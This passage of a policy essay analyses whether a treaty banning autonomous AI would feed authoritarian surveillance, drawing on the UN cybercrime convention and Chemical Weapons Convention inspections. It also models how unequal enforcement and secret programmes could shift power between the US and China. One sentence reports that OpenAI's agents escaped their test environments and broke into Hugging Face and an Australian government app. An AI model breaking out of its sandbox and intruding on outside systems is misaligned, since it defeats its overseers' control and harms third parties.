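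Critics object most to the convention's surveillance powers. Each member must be able to intercept a suspect's communications in real time and share electronic evidence with other members. The sharing covers any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so a country where insulting the ruler carries such a sentence could ask for an exile's emails. A member may refuse if it suspects political persecution, but two governments that persecute their critics have no reason to refuse each other. The convention mostly leaves each country to decide in its own law when the police need a judge's approval.

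The new treaty's text is less extreme than some of its opponents suggest. Meduza, an independent Russian news site based abroad, points out that it does not require governments to store everyone's messages. Russia's Yarovaya law of 2016 does require such storage, for up to six months. Like the new treaty, the Budapest Convention, an older cybercrime treaty with 82 members, requires its members to be able to intercept communications. But most of its European members are subject to the European Court of Human Rights, while many signatories of the new treaty are subject to no comparable court.

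The convention has no legal force yet, so it cannot have increased repression that way. Governments could already be using it to justify repression, but there are no studies of this. The Yarovaya law suggests that Russia, at least, did not need the convention to expand domestic surveillance.

The convention may also expand, as governments will discuss in January 2027 whether to negotiate a protocol. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI, and to make companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism, "historical content" and any other intentional unlawful act online that does substantial harm, and adds powers for electronic surveillance and undercover work.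 The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds new offences. Governments have also failed to agree on how far outside organisations may take part in the convention's meetings.

An AI treaty would be even more vulnerable to this kind of growth, because its technical limits would need regular updates. Its drafters could let a technical committee lower the limit on training compute but require every member to ratify any new duty to monitor people.

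### Searches under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was written to accommodate legal limits on searches. Its inspectors mostly visit declared chemical plants, and the treaty does not require anyone to search homes. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, though none did in the first 25 years. The inspected state must give as much access as it can, but it may take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

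The American law that implements the convention, passed in 1998, turns this into a procedure:

1. Officials ask the owner of the site for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant. They have to show a judge that the convention covers the site and that inspectors selected it by neutral criteria, but they do not need to suspect a crime.
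3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a violation.

The same law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The convention contains no such exception, so the United States gave itself an exemption unrelated to citizens' privacy.

Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, smeared irritant chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a slight burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. About seven years later, after the case had reached the Supreme Court a second time, the Court unanimously threw out her conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Most of the justices reasoned that Congress had not meant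 the law to cover an ordinary local assault. Even a narrow treaty can therefore give officials in a democracy legal authority that they use for something else.

The constitutional clause gives almost no protection to people whose constitution fails to restrain the police. China's constitution forbids unlawful searches of homes, but the police can approve their own search warrants, and no court can strike down a law for violating the constitution. The clause limits what foreign inspectors can demand from a government, but the government remains as free as before to search its own people.

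The clause would still be worth copying because it lets a democracy join without weakening its own courts. Bostrom imagined a world in which a state that protected privacy would be delinquent. Under a clause like this one, that state would be in good standing as long as it offered another way to address suspicions that it was breaking the treaty. An authoritarian government might cite its constitution to keep inspectors out of a secret laboratory, so the duty to offer an alternative matters as much as the constitutional exception.

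### Clauses an AI treaty could contain

| Clause | What it would do | How a government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated sites only | Confine monitoring duties to chip factories, large data centres and the firms that run them | Watch everyone else under its own laws |
| Limits on reuse | Forbid the police and other agencies to use inspection data for anything else | Copy the data secretly |
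| Human-rights conditions | Stop aid and legal cooperation if a member uses the ban against critics | Threaten to leave the treaty |
| Outside review | Let people complain to an independent body that publishes its findings | Reject the body's authority |

The first clause would be the most useful, particularly if it came with a precise definition. Resolution 1373 was easy to abuse because a government could call almost anyone a terrorist. It would be much harder to accuse a journalist of running a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. A ban on "dangerous autonomous systems" would be open to similar abuse as the resolution, since a government could apply the phrase to a program that helps people get round censorship. The treaty could also state that it does not justify monitoring private messages or home computers. That would not stop China from monitoring them, but China could no longer present the monitoring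 as compliance.

Limits on reusing inspection data work best when the data would be of little use for surveillance, as with chip counts and electricity readings. If inspectors can read what customers type into models at data centres, a promise not to misuse that text will not reassure people in a country without independent courts. Records on AI researchers would also be dangerous because they describe people rather than machines.

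Human-rights conditions in an AI treaty would be hard to enforce through expulsion. If members expelled China for persecuting programmers, they would lose their inspectors in Chinese data centres, which is the outcome they would fear most, so the threat would not be credible. Members could more realistically attach conditions to things they can safely withhold, such as monitoring equipment, training and the extradition of suspects. This would give richer members some influence over poor, partly free states, where Shor and colleagues' results suggest the danger is greatest, but very little over Beijing.

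Authoritarian governments would probably resist outside review most. The cybercrime convention lets members take certain disputes to the International Court of Justice, but members can opt out. All three countries that have ratified it have opted out, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Qatar also rejected three of the convention's articles on crimes, saying they contradict Islamic law and the country's social values. An AI treaty could forbid such reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its main articles, but some governments might then stay out.

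Courts in democracies can sometimes force an international body to accept review. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because he had had no chance to contest the evidence. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, partly because the sanctions would have stopped working in Europe if courts kept striking them down. Democracies would have similar influence over an AI treaty if the treaty depended on their courts to enforce it.

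### Would democracies copy the methods?

Democracies have adopted mass surveillance under a shared legal duty before. After the bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union passed a directive in 2006 that required member states to make telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Germany's constitutional court struck down the German version in 2010, and the European Court of Justice annulled the whole directive in 2014. By then, governments had been collecting the records for years, and several kept their national laws after the ruling.

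In 2024 a group of senior officials from EU member states and the European Commission made 42 recommendations that amounted to reviving data retention and weakening encryption, according to Barez and colleagues. Britain had already given bulk interception a new legal basis in 2016, two years before the European Court of Human Rights ruled that its older system violated the right to privacy. These governments acted mostly out of fear of terrorists and criminals, not because an authoritarian rival forced them to, and they would have similar fears about hobbyists with dangerous AI.

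Democratic governments also extend powers to new targets. RUSI's *Authoritarian Abuses* includes Canada among the countries that have used rules against money laundering and terrorist financing for unrelated purposes. In 2022 the Canadian government used emergency powers to freeze bank accounts linked to truckers' protests against Covid rules. Two years later, long after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, a federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably.

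A democracy would have little reason to copy Chinese methods under a ban that covered only large data centres. It would face pressure to do so if the ban covered agents at home, or if a treaty body rated members by how many offenders they caught. Such a rating would make governments that conducted few searches look negligent, much as FATF's list did to governments with few rules for charities. The treaty body could instead rate members on whether their chip records matched what inspectors found. Governments could not improve that rating by reading private messages.

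## Whether unequal enforcement would shift power between states

A country that enforces a ban on autonomous AI better than its rivals ends up with less autonomous AI than they have. If autonomous AI makes countries stronger, better enforcement should make a country weaker relative to its rivals. For example, if China closed every forbidden laboratory on its territory while a few survived in California, China would lose power relative to the United States. Anyone who expects a ban to strengthen surveillance states therefore needs a further reason to think that enforcing it well would make a state more powerful.

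### How enforcement could turn into power

Unequal enforcement might shift power between states in at least four ways. The most obvious is that a state exempts itself from a ban, as the Soviet Union did with its secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat. The state then gains power from its secret laboratory, not from the enforcement.

A government that enforces the ban cheaply could also spend the savings on other things, such as warships. These savings are probably small as long as governments police only chips and companies. For comparison, the US Drug Enforcement Administration costs a little over $3 billion a year, about 0.01% of American output. If a ban cost a democracy ten times that share and an autocracy nothing, the difference would be 0.1% of output. The United States spends about 3% on its armed forces. Policing every home computer would cost far more, and a police state's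 savings might then be large enough to matter.

If the treaty collapsed, the state that restarted development fastest would gain an advantage. A government that had tracked down its chips and researchers to enforce the ban could quickly find them again, while a country with weaker enforcement would have people who had kept working on autonomous AI throughout the ban.

Finally, a government could accuse rivals with weaker enforcement of breaking the treaty, then demand concessions or use the violations as an excuse to leave. Democracies would be more exposed to such accusations because their courts and newspapers publicise violations. Suppose a democracy has 5 units of private violations and 80% of them come to light, while an autocracy has 4 units and 10% come to light. Outsiders see 4 units in the democracy and 0.4 in the autocracy, so the democracy appears to have ten times as many violations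 when it has only 25% more. Other governments could correct for this only if they had their own inspectors in the autocracy.

### A model of leakage and secret programmes

How large would a secret programme have to be to outweigh better enforcement? The following model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let *L* be the amount of forbidden AI work that private people and companies get away with in a country, and *S* the amount its government does in secret. Private work serves national power only in part, so let *w* be the fraction that does. Each country then gets *S* + *wL* from breaking the ban, and the autocracy gains on the democracy if

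*S*(autocracy) − *S*(democracy) > *w* × [*L*(democracy) − *L*(autocracy)].

If private leakage is 5 in the democracy and 1 in the autocracy, and *w* is 0.25, the right-hand side is 1. If the democracy has no secret programme, any autocratic programme larger than 1 then shifts power towards the autocracy, even though the democracy's private leakage is five times that threshold.

The result depends heavily on *w*. If the democracy's government could use everything its outlaws produced, the autocracy would need a programme above 4. If it could use nothing, any programme would be enough. *w* seems likely to be low while the outlaws are hiding from the police, but a government that discovered a rival's secret programme could raise it by offering them an amnesty and jobs. Publication lowers *w*, since rivals can use published work too. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been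 only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A model that a Californian group illegally published might help the Chinese army as much as the American one.

*w* could also be negative. If illegal agents mostly commit fraud and hack hospitals, leakage weakens the country where it happens. With *w* at −0.25, the autocracy comes out 1 unit ahead even though neither government cheats. In that case better enforcement does bring power on its own, which resolves the puzzle. But agents can also do damage abroad, so much of the harm from a badly policed country might fall on other countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research group Forethought, describes how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments over the summer of 2026, broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face and got into an Australian state government's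 parks app.

### When cheating stops paying

So far the autocracy cheats without any risk. Now let *q* be the chance that other members discover the programme, and *F* the penalty they impose, in the same units. Discovery also ends the programme, so cheating pays on average only if

(1 − *q*)*S* > *qF*.

A secret programme is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery, *q*, exceeds *S*/(*S* + *F*), where *S* is the programme's value if it goes undetected and *F* is the penalty if it is discovered. If *S* is 2 and *F* is 8, the threshold is 20%. If *F* is only 2, the threshold rises to 50%.

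A government can also choose how large a programme to run, and larger programmes are easier to find. The table shows which programme size would bring the government the largest average gain if each unit added a fixed number of percentage points to the chance of discovery.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 8 | Penalty of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit adds 5 points | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Each unit adds 10 points | 5 | 1 | 0 |

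If each unit adds 5 points, the penalty has to reach 18 before the most tempting programme shrinks to 1, which is too small to shift the balance of power. If inspectors double the chance of discovery, a penalty of 8 has the same effect. Better detection makes it more likely both that the penalty is imposed and that the programme produces nothing. Members with money to spend on deterrence should therefore probably start with inspectors.

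Some developers of advanced AI expect *q* to be low. DigiconAsia reports that Anthropic's leaders have said training is much easier to conceal than large-scale military infrastructure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes slowing AI development in three steps. He lists coordination with authoritarian governments third, "to the extent this is possible", because compliance is difficult to verify.

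More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, according to *No Red Flags*, an analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That is equivalent to roughly a million H100s. If Chinese officials left 1% of these chips off a declaration, a secret laboratory would have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, ten times as many as it would need to exceed MIRI's training limit in a month.

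A democracy that expected this might start a secret programme of its own. If both governments ran programmes of 3, neither would gain much on the other, but the ban would have failed at its main purpose.

### The gap between the United States and China

The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI index. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, the China specialist Dan Wang puts the current gap at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also gives nine months as the upper end, and says Chinese laboratories face pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

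Sources disagree more than these averages suggest. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026). A US government test put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with an American model released eight months earlier and found the gap widening. The Decoder points out that the testing centre probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap.

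The size of the American lead also depends on the task. In July the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as a turning point. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it significantly worse than the best models at cyberattacks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall, and at least four months behind. Hacking matters more than front-end coding for power between states, so the American lead is probably somewhat more valuable than general rankings suggest.

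The American lead in computing power is much larger. Wang estimates it at seven to one, Parrack at nine to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* at ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explained that a country can have nearly the best model and far fewer chips, because the total number of chips matters most for how widely it can use AI. Training one good model takes only part of a large country's supply.

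China's position is even weaker than these ratios indicate if we count only the computing power it could use secretly. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that China produces about 4% as much AI computing power as the United States and gets most of what it uses from American chips that are smuggled in or rented remotely. A foreign government can switch off rented chips on its territory, so Beijing could hardly build a secret programme on them and would need its smuggled and domestically made chips instead.

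The date of a ban would matter too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. If the United States sold China remote access to its chips, its lead in computing power would fall to between three and five to one by 2030. If it enforced strict export controls, the lead would be between five and seventeen to one. In both cases the lower number assumes China greatly expands its own chip production. A freeze in 2030 could therefore preserve either a modest or an overwhelming American advantage.

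### What a freeze would preserve

A freeze on training would leave existing chips where they are, so the United States would keep most of its lead in computing power for some years. The value of that lead would depend on what the chips could legally do. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow its research because it could keep deploying AI, and nine times as many chips as China would give it about nine times as many AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. But those workers are mostly autonomous agents, which a ban on autonomous AI would make illegal. The chips would then run tools that need people to direct them, so population would matter more, and China has about four times as many people as the United States.

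The lead in models would be less secure. Under MIRI's draft, Americans could keep using their existing models, which are better than China's, but Scher and colleagues list among the plan's costs that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They don't explain exactly how, but American companies could no longer use their extra chips to stay ahead, and once their models stopped improving, rivals could catch up by stealing the weights or distilling the models. Parrack thinks the American lead is illusory in practice if other countries can copy it that easily, and would use a slowdown to improve the laboratories' security.

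The United States would lose its lead much faster if it stopped alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. This was a reasonable guess in 2025 and still fits most estimates of the gap. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country might catch up within a couple of years.

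A freeze would also make other industries more important. The critic of Plan A in *AI 2040* notes that the United States leads China in AI models, commercial jets and the tonnage it puts into orbit, while China leads in batteries, industrial robots, most drones, power plants and much else. American companies hope to make up for some of these weaknesses with AI. If a ban stopped them, China's factories would matter more, regardless of how well Chinese police could find hobbyists who broke it.

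### Who would lose more income

The United States would lose more than China, at least at first. Its largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's output, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, plans to spend $53 billion over three years, Brookings reports. About 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Chinese AI shares had already fallen by 40% between June and early November, Mahmood writes, so investors there had less to lose.

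Losing this investment would not reduce American income by the same amount, though, because much of the spending pays for chips made in Taiwan, and the engineers and power stations would still exist after a ban. MIRI's limits would end the building boom, but companies could keep selling access to current models, so today's revenue might continue. A ban on all autonomous agents would remove much of that revenue too.

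The critic of Plan A also worries about its kill switches. If China depended less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain an advantage from a shutdown that hurt both, and American leaders who foresaw this might refuse to sign. One of the plan's authors replied that the side that is behind generally has more reason to want a deal. By that logic, a Chinese success such as Kimi K3 gives Washington more reason to want a treaty and Beijing less.

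According to Mahmood, some American hawks would like to extend the US lead to two years before negotiating, so that China would accept a bad deal for fear of a worse one. Anthropic also wants the United States and its allies to protect their lead in computing power. Mahmood doubts that a treaty can take away the stronger side's advantage, because arms control has mostly worked between equals. The naval treaty of 1922 is a partial counterexample. Britain, long the largest naval power, accepted equality with the United States, and Japan accepted about 60% of the battleship tonnage allowed to each. Japan knew it could not win a building race, but it increasingly resented the ratio and gave notice after 12 years that it would leave. A treaty that fixed China's computing power at a ninth of America's might last no longer, and would give China a constant reason to cheat.

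### Restarting after a collapse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that someone was secretly building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If the treaty collapsed after five years and both sides had kept their chips, a country with 900,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about a month, while one with 100,000 would need almost ten months. Real chip counts are larger, but a country with nine times as many chips as its rival would start with a considerable advantage.

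A secret laboratory would not overcome this disadvantage through computation alone. With 10,000 H100s running for five years, it could complete about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The country with 900,000 H100s could match that in 20 days.

The cheater's main gain would be knowledge of better methods. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one might do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to a square-root rule, under which a laboratory needs four times the chips to work twice as fast. If the rule also held for very small laboratories, which is a big assumption, one with 1% of a leading American laboratory's chips would work at 10% of its speed. It would need seven and a half years to make the progress the American laboratory makes in nine months. With 4% of the chips, it would need less than four years.

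A fairly small secret programme could therefore catch up during a long ban with a leader that had paused its work. The danger is probably greater than in the earlier model, in which twice the work brings twice the power. The leader could still restart with many more chips, but it would use older methods until it learned the new ones.

Good enforcement would help a country restart AI development, mainly because its chips would already be gathered together and its officials would know where the researchers lived. MIRI's scheme would give every compliant government these advantages, so it would not favour autocracies over democracies. China could order researchers back to work, and American companies could offer them very high salaries.

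After ten or twenty years, the old chips would be nearly useless to anyone trying to build the best AI. The countries with the best chip factories, currently the United States and its partners, would then restart fastest. China's share of chip production is uncertain even four years ahead, as Rhodium's wide range for 2030 shows. A treaty that let each country keep improving its factories would leave countries competing over chipmaking.

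### Smaller states

Many smaller states would enforce a ban poorly, whether democracies or autocracies. Weak states of either kind would fail to stop much private development, but they are unlikely to have large secret programmes. Even Russia, a much stronger state than most, may be as much as four years behind the leaders in AI, according to Mahmood, and Ukrainian drones have damaged some of its data centres.

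These countries could still shift the balance between larger ones by hosting foreign companies' forbidden work. In the model, *L* counts violations on a country's territory, but the benefit goes to whoever owns the results. Suppose Chinese companies did 3 units of forbidden work on rented chips abroad, in addition to the 1 unit at home. With *w* still at 0.25, Beijing would need a secret programme of only 0.25, instead of 1, to come out ahead, and would still have an excellent record of enforcement at home.

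Export controls on AI chips are already enforced unequally. In November the US Commerce Department closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres, and added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, mostly in Southeast Asia, according to Rhodium Group. It also restricted Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, and six other Southeast Asian organisations. Weak enforcement powers can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, has one of the world's most capable governments. It may have had little incentive to stop a profitable trade that broke American rules.

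Countries without advanced AI might gain relative to countries that have it. Kenya could afford a training run at MIRI's limit, so it could train a model as large as any the United States could legally train. It would still lose any benefits that better AI might have brought to its hospitals and farms.

A few smaller states would have real power over the treaty. Even TSMC depends on equipment from the United States and its allies, as AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out. ASML's lithography machines also need spare parts and specialist maintenance, so the Dutch government could slow a factory supplying a secret laboratory, but it could do nothing about chips the laboratory already had. The council governing MIRI's proposed agreement would start with the United States and China, and MIRI expects that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join. The Netherlands,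 South Korea and Japan would be natural candidates, and all three are democracies.

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might be unable to sign a treaty that depended on its factories. A ban could also hurt Taiwan more, for its size, than the United States, because high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brings in more than half of TSMC's revenue. Some Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips discourages China from attacking. If they are right, a ban that reduced this need might make Taiwan less secure.

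### Which measurements would decide the question

The size of any secret programme matters most. Inspectors could add up the chips that a country has made, imported and smuggled in, then subtract those it has declared or scrapped. The remainder is the most chips a secret laboratory could have. SemiAnalysis's figure for restricted chips in China shows that outsiders can estimate at least part of the total.

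Members could estimate the chance of discovering hidden chips by running trials in which one country hides a few thousand chips on its own territory and the others try to find them. A few trials would not give a precise estimate. If inspectors found the chips in 2 trials out of 10, the true chance of discovery could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Governments would also have to hide the chips as carefully as they would if they were cheating, and they might not want to reveal their methods to rivals.

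Auditing a random sample of data centres and chip buyers would give a better estimate of private leakage than counting prosecutions, because a country that looks harder will prosecute more people. Black-market prices are another clue. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips now costs $2.8 million on the black market. A rising price may mean that smuggling has become harder or that buyers want more chips, so investigators would also need to know how many chips were being sold.

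Nobody has a good way to measure *w*, the fraction of private work that serves national power, but the other measurements might make knowing it unnecessary. In the original example, an autocracy with a secret programme above 4 would come out ahead for any *w* between 0 and 1. If it had no secret programme and did no forbidden work abroad, its better enforcement would leave it behind for any *w* above 0.
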